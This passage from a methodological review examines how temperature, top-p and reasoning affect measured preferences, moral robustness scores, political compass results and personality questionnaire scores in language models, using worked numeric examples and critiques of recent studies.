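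Order effects also appear where indifference is a less natural explanation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier experiments in which reordering the options lowered models' performance by 13–75%, and others in which 43 models favored the letter "A" even after the experimenters randomized the order. Such results make it harder to treat the habit as a way of expressing indifference in particular, although a model could fall back on a letter when it doesn't know the right answer, much as it might when it has no preference. According to *GYROval*, researchers agree that the bias is large but disagree about its direction and about whether models favor a letter or a place in the list. Swapping two options labeled A and B cancels both biases, because each option's letter and place change together.

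The size of position bias can vary with the material, which affects comparisons between averages. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyzes experiments in which models chose between texts written by language models and rival texts. Across 27 runs, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, position decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions, but only 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. The model chose its own text in 83% of the comparisons that it decided the same way in both orders, but in only 63% of all comparisons. The overall figure therefore understates how much the model preferred its own writing.

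A model's tendency to choose the first text can also vary between runs. GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice in one day and chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

If the letter bias differs between pairs, temperature can change which of two preferences looks stronger. Suppose the kayak beats the horse by 1 with no letter bias, while a bicycle beats the horse by 2 with a letter bias of 5. At temperature 1, the kayak averages 73% and the bicycle 52%. At temperature 5, the kayak averages 55% and the bicycle 58%. Both beat the horse on average at both temperatures, but a ranking based on these averages would put the kayak first at temperature 1 and the bicycle first at temperature 5.

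### Why mean ratings drift towards the middle

On a rating scale, temperature affects the mean as well as the spread. Suppose a model rates the importance of loyalty from 1 to 5, and the logits for the five ratings are −2, −1, 0, 2 and 3. Greedy decoding returns 5. The mean rating is 4.9 at temperature 0.5, 4.6 at temperature 1, 4.1 at temperature 2 and 3.3 at temperature 10. As the temperature rises, the probability of each rating approaches 20%, so the mean approaches 3, the midpoint of the scale.

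For a scale from 0 to 5, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, write the mean at temperature T as

μ(T) = Σ_n n · exp(z_n / T) / Σ_m exp(z_m / T)

where z_n is the logit of rating n. Differentiating this formula gives the direction of the drift. The mean changes at a rate of −Cov(n, z) / T², where the covariance measures whether higher ratings tend to have higher logits under the current probabilities. If they do, heating lowers the mean, and if lower ratings have the higher logits, heating raises it.

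As temperature rises, the mean rating can move away from the midpoint before drifting back towards it. A model may give 3 the highest probability but give more of the remaining probability to 4 and 5 than to 1 and 2. Greedy decoding hides this lean because it always returns 3. With logits of −1, −1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for ratings 1 to 5, the mean rises to about 3.6 at temperature 1, then falls back towards 3 at higher temperatures.

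Changing the temperature can also reverse the order of two items' mean ratings. Suppose the model is almost certain to rate loyalty 4, because the logit for that rating is 8 above each of the others. For fairness, the logits are 0 for a rating of 1, 0.5 for ratings of 2 to 4, and 1 for a rating of 5. Under greedy decoding, fairness gets a 5 and loyalty a 4. At temperature 1, the mean rating is 3.4 for fairness and 4.0 for loyalty. With one prompt per item, temperature can't reverse the order when there are only two possible answers, but it can reverse the order of means on a longer scale.

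The problem matters in practice when models stand in for survey respondents. The models' answers are usually less varied than people's, and some researchers raise the temperature to compensate. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) warns that either a high or a low temperature can make predictions less accurate, because a high one also pulls the expected answer towards the center of the scale and a low one concentrates the answers on the most probable option.

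*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in both OpinionGPT, a model trained to express the opinions of particular groups, and a model given descriptions of the respondents in its prompt. At low temperatures, both gave the same answer every time to several survey questions. At high temperatures, their answers varied more, but invalid replies became much more common, especially from OpinionGPT. The main comparisons between the two approaches held at every temperature tested.

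### Political scores at temperatures from 0 to 2

In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues ran the most detailed temperature sweep of a rating-scale measure. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to +10. The scoring rule is secret, so they submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and reconstructed the rule from the results.

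The researchers tested eight open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of language, wording, answer labels and other features. Each model answered as itself and in assigned political roles, such as "libertarian left". Because the researchers read the logits of the four answers directly, they could compute the scores at any temperature without sampling error. They did this for the four largest models, at temperatures from 0 to 2.

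Their "signal" is the spread between the average scores of the different roles. It fell steadily as the temperature rose, in all four models and on both axes. Midpoint drift explains this well. An even spread over the four answers gives a score of (0, 0), so raising the temperature pulls every role's average towards that point and closer to the others. But the signal measures how well a model can play different roles, so its decline doesn't show that the model's own political lean is fragile.

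Debevc and colleagues divide the total noise into variation between answers to the same prompt and variation between prompts. The total stayed roughly flat across temperatures, but more of it appeared as variation between answers at high temperatures and as sensitivity to small changes in the prompt at low ones. They conclude that greedy decoding can look more stable than it is.

In the kayak example with three wordings, each choice of the kayak counts as 1 and each choice of the horse as 0. At temperature 0, the variance over all answers is 0.22, and all of it comes from differences between the wordings. At temperature 1, the variance is 0.24, but only 0.08 of it comes from differences between the wordings, and the rest comes from variation between repeated answers to the same wording. A researcher who repeated a single wording at temperature 0 would see no variation and might report a perfectly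 stable preference, because at that temperature the model's uncertainty appears only when the wording changes.

Temperature made little difference to Gemma, which Debevc and colleagues attribute to overconfidence from post-training. That fits Ansari's finding that a smaller Gemma 3 model puts almost all its probability on one "random" number. Temperature mattered much more for Qwen, whose answers were less concentrated. Greedy decoding made the Qwen models so sensitive to the prompt on the social axis that noise from the prompt was greater there than on the economic axis. At temperature 1, this noise was usually greater on the economic axis.

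Debevc and colleagues recommend temperature 1, partly because they say it maximizes the signal. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that the signal falls steadily as temperature rises from 0. Their better argument is that temperature 1 avoids exaggerating small differences between prompts.

A model that ignores the statements can also score near the center. In the standard layout, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about (0, +4.4), which looks clearly authoritarian. To prevent this, the researchers averaged over four layouts, reversing the order of the answers, the order of their labels, both or neither. Any model that chooses only by label or position then scores (0, 0). In the same way, averaging a forced choice over both orders turns "always A" into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret that split as indifference, but Debevc and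 colleagues warn against reading a (0, 0) score as moderation.

The researchers could tell the cases apart by looking at the most probable answer to each statement, because temperature can't change that answer. In the smallest Gemma model, it pointed towards the libertarian left 50% of the time, the same as chance. In the largest, it did so for about 70% of statements on each axis. When the researchers told the largest model to answer as a centrist, the share of "strong" answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%. Its score moved towards the center mainly because its answers became milder.

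### A robustness score that temperature can make infinite

Some measures depend on temperature by definition. Costa and colleagues had 15 models each play 100 characters and answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Psychologists use its 30 questions, rated from 0 to 5, to measure concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered each question ten times as each character at temperature 0.1, which took 30,000 requests per model.

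They define "moral robustness" as

R = 1 / σ̄

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the ratings for one character and question, averaged over all characters and questions. As the temperature approaches 0, repeated answers become identical, σ̄ approaches 0 and R goes to infinity. Costa and colleagues point this out themselves. Any model without exact ties would reach infinite robustness this way, whatever its moral views.

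The scores at temperature 0.1 ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This 33-fold range is less dramatic than it looks because low temperatures magnify small differences. For example, if two models choose between ratings 3 and 4 on every question, one with a logit gap of 0.5 and the other with a gap of 1, their robustness scores are 2.1 and 2.3 at temperature 1, but 12 and 148 at temperature 0.1.

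A score of 108 also depends on very few answers. If nine out of ten answers agree and the other is one point away, the standard deviation is 0.32. Claude's average standard deviation of about 0.009 would result if 3% of the character-question combinations had one answer that differed by a point and the rest had none.

The ranking is more credible than the ratios. Costa and colleagues used token probabilities to calculate the robustness of five OpenAI models at other temperatures, and the models' ranking stayed the same throughout the range. The calculations agreed well with real samples at temperatures 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. But the widest differences were between companies, and these tests covered only OpenAI's models.

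Model family explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness, which Costa and colleagues take as evidence that post-training determines robustness. This is plausible, since post-training concentrates probability on a few answers even for questions that involve no values. For the same reason, the robustness score is better understood as measuring how concentrated a model's answers are at a given temperature than as measuring moral conviction.

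Their other measure, "moral susceptibility", is the spread of the mean ratings across characters. It has no such built-in limit and changed less with temperature. It also varied much less between models, with the highest score only 1.6 times the lowest.

### How top-p removes a minority answer

Temperature changes every share a little, while top-p leaves some shares unchanged and moves others to 0% or 100%. Suppose a model answers "A" 92% of the time and "B" 8% of the time, and top-p is then set to 0.9. "A" alone exceeds the threshold, so the sampler discards "B" and the model always answers "A".

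Now suppose the preference is 85% to 15%. "A" alone falls short of the 90% threshold, so the sampler keeps "B" as well, and the shares stay at 85% and 15%.

Raising the temperature can bring back an answer that top-p had discarded, as it did with the evasive replies in the first kayak example. At temperature 1.5, the 92% to 8% preference becomes 84% to 16%, so top-p keeps "B", which appears in 16% of the answers.

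| Preference at temperature 1 | With top-p 0.9 | With temperature 1.5, then top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 / 15 | 85 / 15 | 76 / 24 |
| 92 / 8 | 100 / 0 | 84 / 16 |
| 99 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

For two answers, the cutoff has a simple formula. The less likely answer disappears when the preference gap is at least

T · ln( p / (1 − p) )

With a top-p of 0.9, the weaker of two answers is never sampled once the gap between them reaches 2.2 at temperature 1, or 3.3 at temperature 1.5. With a top-p of 0.99, which Anthropic made its default in 2025, the cutoff at temperature 1 is 4.6. Gaps of 5 and 50 then both produce the leading answer every time, so taking more samples can't distinguish them. At a top-p of 0.5 or less, the leading answer always reaches the threshold, so a choice between two answers becomes greedy decoding.

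*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes top-p as better than keeping a fixed number of tokens because the set of candidates grows when many are plausible and shrinks when few are. This helps produce readable text but is a disadvantage for measuring preferences, because it erases differences in strength among the strongest preferences while keeping those among the weaker ones. Top-p therefore changes the fitted scores unevenly, whereas changing only the temperature shrinks or grows them together.

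Like temperature, top-p can't reverse the answer to a single forced choice, because the sampler always keeps the most probable token. But it can abruptly reverse an average. In the example with three wordings, the kayak averages 58% at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. The horse has 62% in the "select" and "rather have" wordings, so once top-p drops to that level, the sampler excludes the kayak from both, and the kayak's average falls to 33%.

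On a rating scale, top-p often works against midpoint drift. In the loyalty example, the ratings 5 and 4 together hold 95% of the probability at temperature 1. A top-p of 0.9 removes the other three ratings and raises the mean from 4.6 to 4.7.

### Experiments that varied top-p

Few experiments have varied top-p when measuring choices. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could predict where people click on a screen. The human data came from 12 studies in which 3,431 people saw pictures of websites and apps and clicked where they would go to complete a task. The model received the same pictures and tasks, along with a list of the elements it could click.

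The researchers set temperature and top-p to 1 in the main condition and lowered one of them to 0.2 in each of two others. Neither change significantly affected how closely the model's clicks or multiple-choice answers matched people's. Both made its open-ended answers slightly more alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, their diversity in meaning fell from 0.70 to 0.66 with the lower temperature and to 0.65 with the lower top-p.

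This is weak evidence about how top-p affects the model's own preferences. In all three of these conditions, GPT-4.1 simulated a whole population and wrote down how many people would click each element, so a single reply contained the entire distribution. Lowering top-p affected the choice of each token in that reply, such as the digits of a count, but didn't remove the less popular elements from the list.

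In another condition, the model simulated one person at a time, which is closer to repeated sampling of a choice. At the default settings, the simulated people clicked an average of only 1.2 different elements per task, compared with 9 for real people, so top-p would have had almost nothing left to remove.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about Kuric and colleagues' results. They ran each condition once, after trial runs had shown little variation between repetitions. They also work at UXtweak, whose user-research platform supplied the human data, so they have a commercial interest in whether models can replace human participants.

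*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated design preferences. The model's answers differed significantly from people's in 38% of tasks with top-p at 0.2, and in 41% with temperature at 0.2. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate at the default settings. The answers also remained almost evenly spread, with a normalized entropy of 0.94 in both conditions, where 1 means that every option is equally popular. This would be surprising if the model had sampled each choice separately at these settings, but it makes sense if the model wrote out the preferences of a population, as in the click study.

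Evidence on top-p is scarce partly because researchers are advised to change only one setting at a time. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) varied temperature but left top-p at its default, citing documentation for OpenAI's models that recommends adjusting one or the other. Following this advice makes results easier to interpret, but it leads researchers to vary temperature rather than top-p. Ansari's calculations for random numbers and Thennal D K and Hatzel's story experiment found small or inconsistent effects of top-p, but neither concerned preferences. For forced choices between outcomes, the arithmetic above is currently better evidence than any of these experiments.

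### Preferences written out as probabilities

Asking a model to write out a distribution changes what temperature can do, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, October 2026) shows more directly. Huang and colleagues gave models a traveler's description, a departure airport and a list of 300 American airports, and asked for the probability of each destination. They tested ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 with three departure airports and two traveler descriptions, repeating each combination ten times for a total of 600 calls.

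To measure stability, they used the Jaccard index to compare the five most probable destinations in different replies. For each pair of lists, the index divides the number of airports in both by the number in either. Identical lists score 1, and lists that differ by one airport score 4/6, or 0.67. The average was 0.93 at temperature 0.2 and 0.81 at temperature 1.0. If no two lists differed by more than one airport, these averages would mean that about 79% of pairs were identical at temperature 0.2 and 44% at temperature 1.0.

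The decline in overlap wasn't smooth, and the lowest value, 0.77, came at temperature 0.8. Higher temperatures also spread out the written probabilities slightly. The top five destinations' share fell from 54% at temperature 0.2 to 49% at 1.0.

These changes are much smaller than we would expect from sampling one destination at a time. If a model gave two airports probabilities of 15% and 5% at temperature 1, it would choose the first three times as often as the second. At temperature 0.2, the ratio would be 3⁵, or 243 to 1. When the model writes "0.15" and "0.05" instead, lowering the temperature makes it more likely to write the same numbers again, but doesn't raise those numbers to the fifth power.

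Model size mattered far more than temperature. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama were given the same prompts at temperature 0.2, but their top five destinations for the travelers had an average overlap of only 0.12, even though each model was fairly consistent with itself.

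## How sampling differences build up in long answers and reasoning

Temperature can't reverse a choice between two one-token answers when the model answers immediately, but it can when the model writes something first. Temperature then affects every token the model writes, and a token sampled early can change the preference gap between "A" and "B".

### A reversal within a single prompt

Suppose a model writes one opening word and then picks the kayak or the horse. It opens with "Convenience" 55% of the time and "Companionship" 45% of the time. After "Convenience", it picks the kayak 55% of the time. After "Companionship", it picks the horse 99% of the time.

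Greedy decoding takes r1, because 55% is more than 45%, and then takes "A" for the same reason. Sampling at temperature 1 gives a different result. The share of "B" is 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.99, or 69%. The table applies the softmax formula to both steps:

| Temperature | Share of r1, and of "A" after r1 | "B" after r2 | "B" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | r2 never occurs | 0% |
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99.9% | 22% |
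| 0.23 | 71% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 1 | 55% | 99% | 69% |
| 2 | 53% | 91% | 68% |
| 5 | 51% | 71% | 60% |

At low temperatures, nearly all "A" answers come from opening with r1 and then choosing "A". Both steps have a gap of 0.2, so the share of "A" is roughly the square of the first column. That share is 50% when the column is at 70.7%, which happens at a temperature of about 0.23. As the temperature rises past that point, the majority answer changes from "A" to "B".

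The reversal in the previous section appeared only when the researcher averaged results across several wordings. Here a single prompt is enough, because the openings the model generates act like different wordings.

An experimenter who sets the temperature to 0 to find the model's "real" preference will record "A", although the model answers "B" in more than two-thirds of its replies at temperature 1. The most probable complete reply is r2 followed by "B", with 45%, while the greedy reply, r1 followed by "A", has only 30%. When a model writes before choosing, sampling many complete replies and counting the final choices is safer.

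Top-p can also reverse the result, which it can't do when the answer is a single letter. With top-p at 0.6 and temperature 1, the sampler keeps both openings and the model answers "B" 70% of the time. With top-p at 0.5, the sampler keeps only r1 and then only "A", so the model always picks the kayak.

Reading the logits no longer gives a simple answer either, because the gap is 0.2 in favor of "A" after one opening and 4.6 in favor of "B" after the other. Neither number is the model's preference gap for the question, and a researcher who generated only one opening would not know about the other.

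### From one word to hundreds

A temperature change that hardly affects any single token can determine whether two long replies match, because small differences multiply over a long text. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the model has two candidate tokens, and the leading one has a probability of 99% at temperature 1. The chance that the sampler takes the leading token every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. That chance rises to 99% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 1% at temperature 1.5.

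Most of these differences don't affect a model's stated preference. A model that writes "glad" instead of "happy" will probably reach the same conclusion. Only an experiment can show how often a difference in the text leads to a different choice.

If a prompt asks for the choice before the reasons, the reasons can't affect the choice, because the model has already written it. The one-token rule therefore still applies to the choice, however long the explanation is. If the reasons come first, the choice depends on every token sampled in them.

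### Repeating the same question

*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared short choices with free text in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two sets of questions. The first was the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 40 short descriptions of people. The model rates how similar it is to each person on a six-point scale. The second had 1,613 everyday scenarios, each with a choice between two actions that serve conflicting values.

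They asked every question ten times. In a separate task, they had the models write freely about the same questions, again ten times each, and classified the stance of each text. The table shows the share of questions on which all ten answers agreed:

| Model | Portraits: rating | Portraits: free text | Scenarios: action | Scenarios: free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 0% | 57.5% | 100% | 47.9% |
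| Llama-3-8B | 22.5% | 23% | 70.7% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 10% | 99.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.5% | 38% | 73% | 41.8% |

Mistral gave each of the 40 portraits the same rating all ten times, but its free-text answers took a consistent stance on only four of them. The ratings alone would make the model look perfectly stable. In the scenarios, all four models were less consistent in free text than in the forced choice.

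The prompts help explain this. For the portraits, Du and colleagues told the models to state the option first, then their confidence, then a reason, so the rating was close to a one-token answer with no reasoning before it. In free text, the stance depends on many sampled tokens. The free-text figures also combine two kinds of instability, switching sides and taking no side, because the models sometimes just repeated the prompt. A model that takes the same side in nine texts and no side in the tenth counts as inconsistent, even though it never contradicts itself.

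GLM4 shows the opposite pattern on the portraits. None of its ratings stayed the same across all ten repetitions, but its stance was consistent on more than half of the items. This can happen because a model that alternates between "like me" and "very much like me" changes its rating but not its stance. Requiring ten identical ratings is also a strict test. A model that gives its most common rating 93% of the time still has about an even chance of giving a different one at least once in ten answers.

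Du and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. If these ratings reflected how firmly a model held its choice, they should have been higher for questions it answered consistently. The correlation between confidence and consistency ranged from −0.36 to 0.30, depending on the model and the type of question, and was often close to zero. A model that gives nearly the same rating every time would produce a weak correlation however consistent its answers were, so these results don't prove that the ratings are meaningless. But they are a good reason to repeat a question rather than ask the model how sure it is.

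A low temperature doesn't remove variation when the leading answers are nearly tied. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times on each query at temperature 0.2. More than half of the queries in what they call a subjective task produced inconsistent answers, while both models were highly consistent on mathematics questions.

The subjective task was to predict the emoji that goes with a tweet, so the result isn't a finding about values. A model can switch between two laughing faces without any change in what it values. "More than half" is the share of queries with inconsistent answers, not the share of answers that changed. If one different answer in five makes a query inconsistent, a query whose leading answer has a probability of about 87% has an even chance of being counted as inconsistent. With two candidates and a one-token answer,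 87% at temperature 0.2 corresponds to a logit gap of only 0.38, or a split of 59 to 41 at temperature 1. Such near-ties are plausible for emoji. The experiment shows that temperature 0.2 isn't low enough to hide them, but it doesn't measure how common they are among questions of value.

Single answers can vary while a ranking built from many of them stays the same. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested this for long answers. They used five families of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in a base and an aligned version. The questions came from DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, and OpinionQA, which supplied 63 questions on public issues such as crime, health and automation.

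Nair and Wang told the models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each question, starting with those that reflected the values the models found most fitting. GPT-4o then split the replies into arguments and tagged each one with values from a list of 301, such as honesty or privacy. A value scored higher the earlier it first appeared in the replies that mentioned it. Nair and Wang averaged these scores over all the questions to rank each model's values.

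To see how much this ranking depended on chance, they sampled ten replies at temperature 0.9 and computed the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of samples. This correlation equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The aligned models' rankings agreed more across samples than the base models'. The agreement was statistically significant for most models, but OLMo's rankings agreed poorly. Rankings from the everyday dilemmas agreed more than those from the public issues.

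The improvement after alignment fits earlier evidence that post-training concentrates probability on fewer replies. Alignment may have given the models a clearer order of values, or it may only have made the texts they wrote more similar each time. Since Nair and Wang kept the temperature at 0.9, their experiment can't show how much of the disagreement a lower temperature would remove.

They conclude from the difference between the two datasets that value preferences are more robust in everyday situations than on social issues. But the datasets also differ in size. With ten arguments per reply and up to five values per argument, 63 questions yield about ten tags for each of the 301 values, while 1,360 dilemmas yield over 200. Rankings based on so few tags would agree less even if the models were equally consistent in both domains. Comparing 63 randomly chosen dilemmas with the 63 public questions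 would test whether dataset size explains the difference.

Nair and Wang also compared the long answers with short ones, in which the models only had to reply "Action 1" or "Action 2" to each dilemma. They scored the values behind these choices with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates individual players from the results of team games, by treating each action as a team and the values behind it as the players. The scores correlated only weakly with the rankings from long answers. The rankings from long answers also varied with the number of arguments. Those from replies with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with those from replies with 5.

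Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring. A value scores well in the short format if the model chooses the side it belongs to, and in the long format if the model mentions it early. A model could choose honesty over kindness in most dilemmas and still open its essays with kindness out of tact. Even so, if the ranking from one-word choices poorly predicts the values in long answers, showing that this ranking survives changes in temperature doesn't establish that the long-answer ranking will.

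### Is consistency "intrinsic"?

In an early experiment reported in *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) varied the temperature and tested consistency on 500 moral questions in two ways. In one test, the model answered the same question five times. In the other, it answered five paraphrases of it, written by another language model. As the temperature rose, the repeated answers became less consistent, while consistency across the paraphrases hardly changed. From this, the researchers draw the strong conclusion that moral consistency is "an intrinsic property" of language models and not a function of temperature.

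Their score, Semantic Graph Entropy (SaGE), compares the principles behind the answers. For each question and answer, a language model writes a "rule of thumb", such as a sentence about when one ought to keep a promise. Software then measures how similar the five rules are in meaning. The scores correlated moderately (0.59) with human judgments of whether answers were equivalent, which was better than the alternatives Bonagiri and colleagues tried.

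The three wordings of the kayak question show how such a pattern can arise. The preference gap was 5 in the kayak's favor for "prefer" and 0.5 in the horse's favor for both "select" and "rather have". If we draw two answers, either to the same wording or to two different ones, they agree this often:

| Temperature | Same wording | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% |
| 1 | 68% | 43% |
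| 2 | 63% | 47% |

Repeated answers to the same wording agree much less as the temperature rises. Agreement between different wordings changes less, and even improves, because randomness has two opposing effects on it. "Select" and "rather have" tend to favor the same option, so randomness makes their answers agree less often. Randomness also makes "prefer" agree with them more often, because it tends to favor the other option. With a different mix of wordings, the two effects could cancel out, and agreement between wordings would stay the same as the temperature rises.

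Temperature can therefore strongly affect every individual answer even when the line for paraphrases is flat. A flat line doesn't require the model to have a fixed trait called consistency. Similarly, the total noise in the political scores from Debevc and colleagues stayed flat while the variation shifted from one source to another.

One part of the claim in *SaGE* holds up well, namely that lowering the temperature doesn't eliminate inconsistency between paraphrases. Even a model that always gives the same answer to a repeated question can change its answer when the question is reworded. Mistral never changed a portrait rating when Du and colleagues repeated a question, but only about 21% of its ratings stayed the same after minor changes to the prompts.

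Other results in the same paper count against the stronger claim implied by "intrinsic". When Bonagiri and colleagues added a human-written rule of thumb to the prompt, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.438 to 0.548. Because one extra sentence can change the property this much, it belongs to the combination of model and prompt. The scores also differed widely between models, from about 0.25 for the smallest to 0.68 for the best.

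Newer models can do much better on a simpler test. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models ten moral scenarios, each worded two ways. Every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten scenarios. The improvement over the 2024 results is hard to measure, because ten scenarios are few and a yes-or-no verdict is easier to repeat than a rule of thumb. Still, Madur's results suggest that the inconsistency in the 2024 results was not a permanent feature of language models.

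### Does reasoning make the final choice more stable?

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, which could make their stated preferences more or less stable. Sampling more tokens might lead a model to a different conclusion, but reasoning that starts differently can also reach the same choice, as when two people solve an equation by different methods.

Reasoning can also make a divided preference look decisive. Suppose a model reasons its way towards A in 60% of runs and towards B in 40%, and its final letter matches its reasoning 99.9% of the time. A researcher who reads the logits of the final letter will find a gap of 6.9 between the two letters in every run, which looks like a very strong preference, even though the model chooses A in only 60% of runs. Lowering the temperature for the final letter alone would change almost nothing, because the model has already made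 its choice in the reasoning.

Madur compared the same models with and without reasoning. He wrote 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, family loyalty and pandemic triage, and put each to five models in an "instant" and a "thinking" mode. The models gave a verdict, a confidence rating, the ethical framework they were applying (such as utilitarian or deontological) and a short justification. He took three answers per scenario and mode and compared the majorities:

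| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The verdict was the same with and without thinking in at least 91% of scenarios. In every model, thinking changed the stated framework more often than the verdict, so the models often reached the same verdict but named a different framework. Du and colleagues found a similar difference between forced choices and explanations.

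Some of the changed verdicts may be due to chance rather than reasoning. Within a single mode, the verdict varied across the three samples on up to seven of the 100 scenarios, even though Madur set the temperature to 0 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. If a model gives one verdict two-thirds of the time, three samples will produce a majority for the other verdict in about a quarter of cases. Comparing two separate batches of instant answers in the same way could show how many changes come from chance.

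The models also differed in how much they reasoned. Claude used an average of 33 tokens, about two sentences, so its stable verdicts are weak evidence about long reasoning. The two models that reasoned longest changed their verdicts most often, but Gemini changed fewer than GPT-5.5 despite using six times as many tokens. Gemini's "instant" mode still allowed a minimal amount of reasoning. The table covers only five models, which differ in many other ways, so it can't show that longer reasoning causes more changes.

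There is some evidence that thinking makes verdicts more even-handed. Madur gave models ten scenarios in three versions each, which differed only in a detail such as a person's nationality or religion. With thinking on, the number of scenarios with conflicting verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. However, Claude and DeepSeek were consistent on only nine of ten pairs of paraphrases with thinking on, down from all ten. Most of these differences involve a single scenario.

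Thinking also seemed to bring the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where their instant verdicts had differed. Of the ten pairs of models, an average of 5.4 agreed in instant mode and 6.7 in thinking mode. Madur warns that the result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons he made. Selection probably also explains part of the increase, because he picked these scenarios for their disagreement and some of that disagreement was chance. A second round of instant answers would probably have agreed more too. The instant verdicts had been unanimous on the other 79 scenarios, and thinking introduced a dissenting verdict in four of them.

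Zhang and colleagues studied how context affects value scores, which is a different kind of stability. They asked models survey questions after describing situations with varying degrees of economic pressure, social pressure, hierarchy or risk, and compared direct answers with those given after the instruction "Let's think step by step". Reasoning reduced the overall effect of context from 1.58 to 1.39 on their measure, a drop of 12%, although the paper gives it as 8%. But the effect of risky situations rose by 13%. Reasoning changed the average scores only slightly. The largest shift, towards pleasure as a value, was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1.

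This suggests that reasoning makes models somewhat less sensitive to how a question is framed, except where the framing involves danger. It doesn't show whether reasoning makes repeated answers to the same question agree more often, because a model could be unaffected by framing and still reach different conclusions from one run to the next.

Madur's results don't settle that question either, because he gives the variation between repeated answers as a single range for all models and both modes. He has published the 2,963 raw responses, so others could calculate the variation for each mode, but three answers per scenario would give only a rough estimate. The answer to the question may also depend on the model. In the accuracy tests by Yang and colleagues, looser sampling settings damaged written reasoning much more in a small assistant model than in a large one.

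A direct test would put each question to a model dozens of times in both modes, at several temperatures, and compare how often the model makes each final choice. Researchers could run this test on open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5, but not on Claude, because Anthropic's interface for extended thinking already rejected a temperature of 0 when Madur ran his experiment.

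## Personality and wellbeing questionnaires at different temperatures

Psychologists wrote personality questionnaires for people. Respondents rate many statements, and the ratings are averaged into a few scores, so temperature can affect a model's scores through both the rating scale and the averaging. *Who is GPT-3?* (Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg, 2022) was an early attempt to give such questionnaires to a language model, and explored the personality, values and demographics of OpenAI's GPT-3. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether temperature changes the scores.

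### From statements to a trait score

Most of these questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry, anger and low mood). *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gives models the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Each item completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who" with a description such as "is talkative" or "is reserved". The model replies with a number on a five-point scale of agreement.

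The score for a trait is the average of the ratings for its items, as *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes. Agreeing that one is reserved indicates low extraversion, so the researcher subtracts the ratings for such items from 6 before averaging. A model that rates "talkative" 2 and "reserved" 5 gets an extraversion score of 1.5, the average of 2 and 1.

Reversed items keep a habit of agreeing from looking like a personality trait. A model that answers 4 to every statement on a five-point scale gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, so with equal numbers of each, its average score is 3. A score of 3 can therefore mean that the model describes itself as moderate or that its answers contradict each other.

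Reverse-scoring leaves a rating of 3 unchanged (6 − 3 = 3), so trait scores should drift toward the midpoint as single ratings do. As the temperature rises, scores above 3 should eventually fall and scores below 3 should rise. The model that always answers 4 is an exception, because its ratings drift but its score stays at 3.

*FATE-5* (2026) warns that questionnaire items may appear in the models' training data, and that scores can vary with prompt wording and answer format. If a model has memorized the usual answer to an item, the preference gap for that answer is probably large. The score would then stay about the same at most temperatures, but it would be weak evidence about the model's personality.

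### Scores that hardly moved

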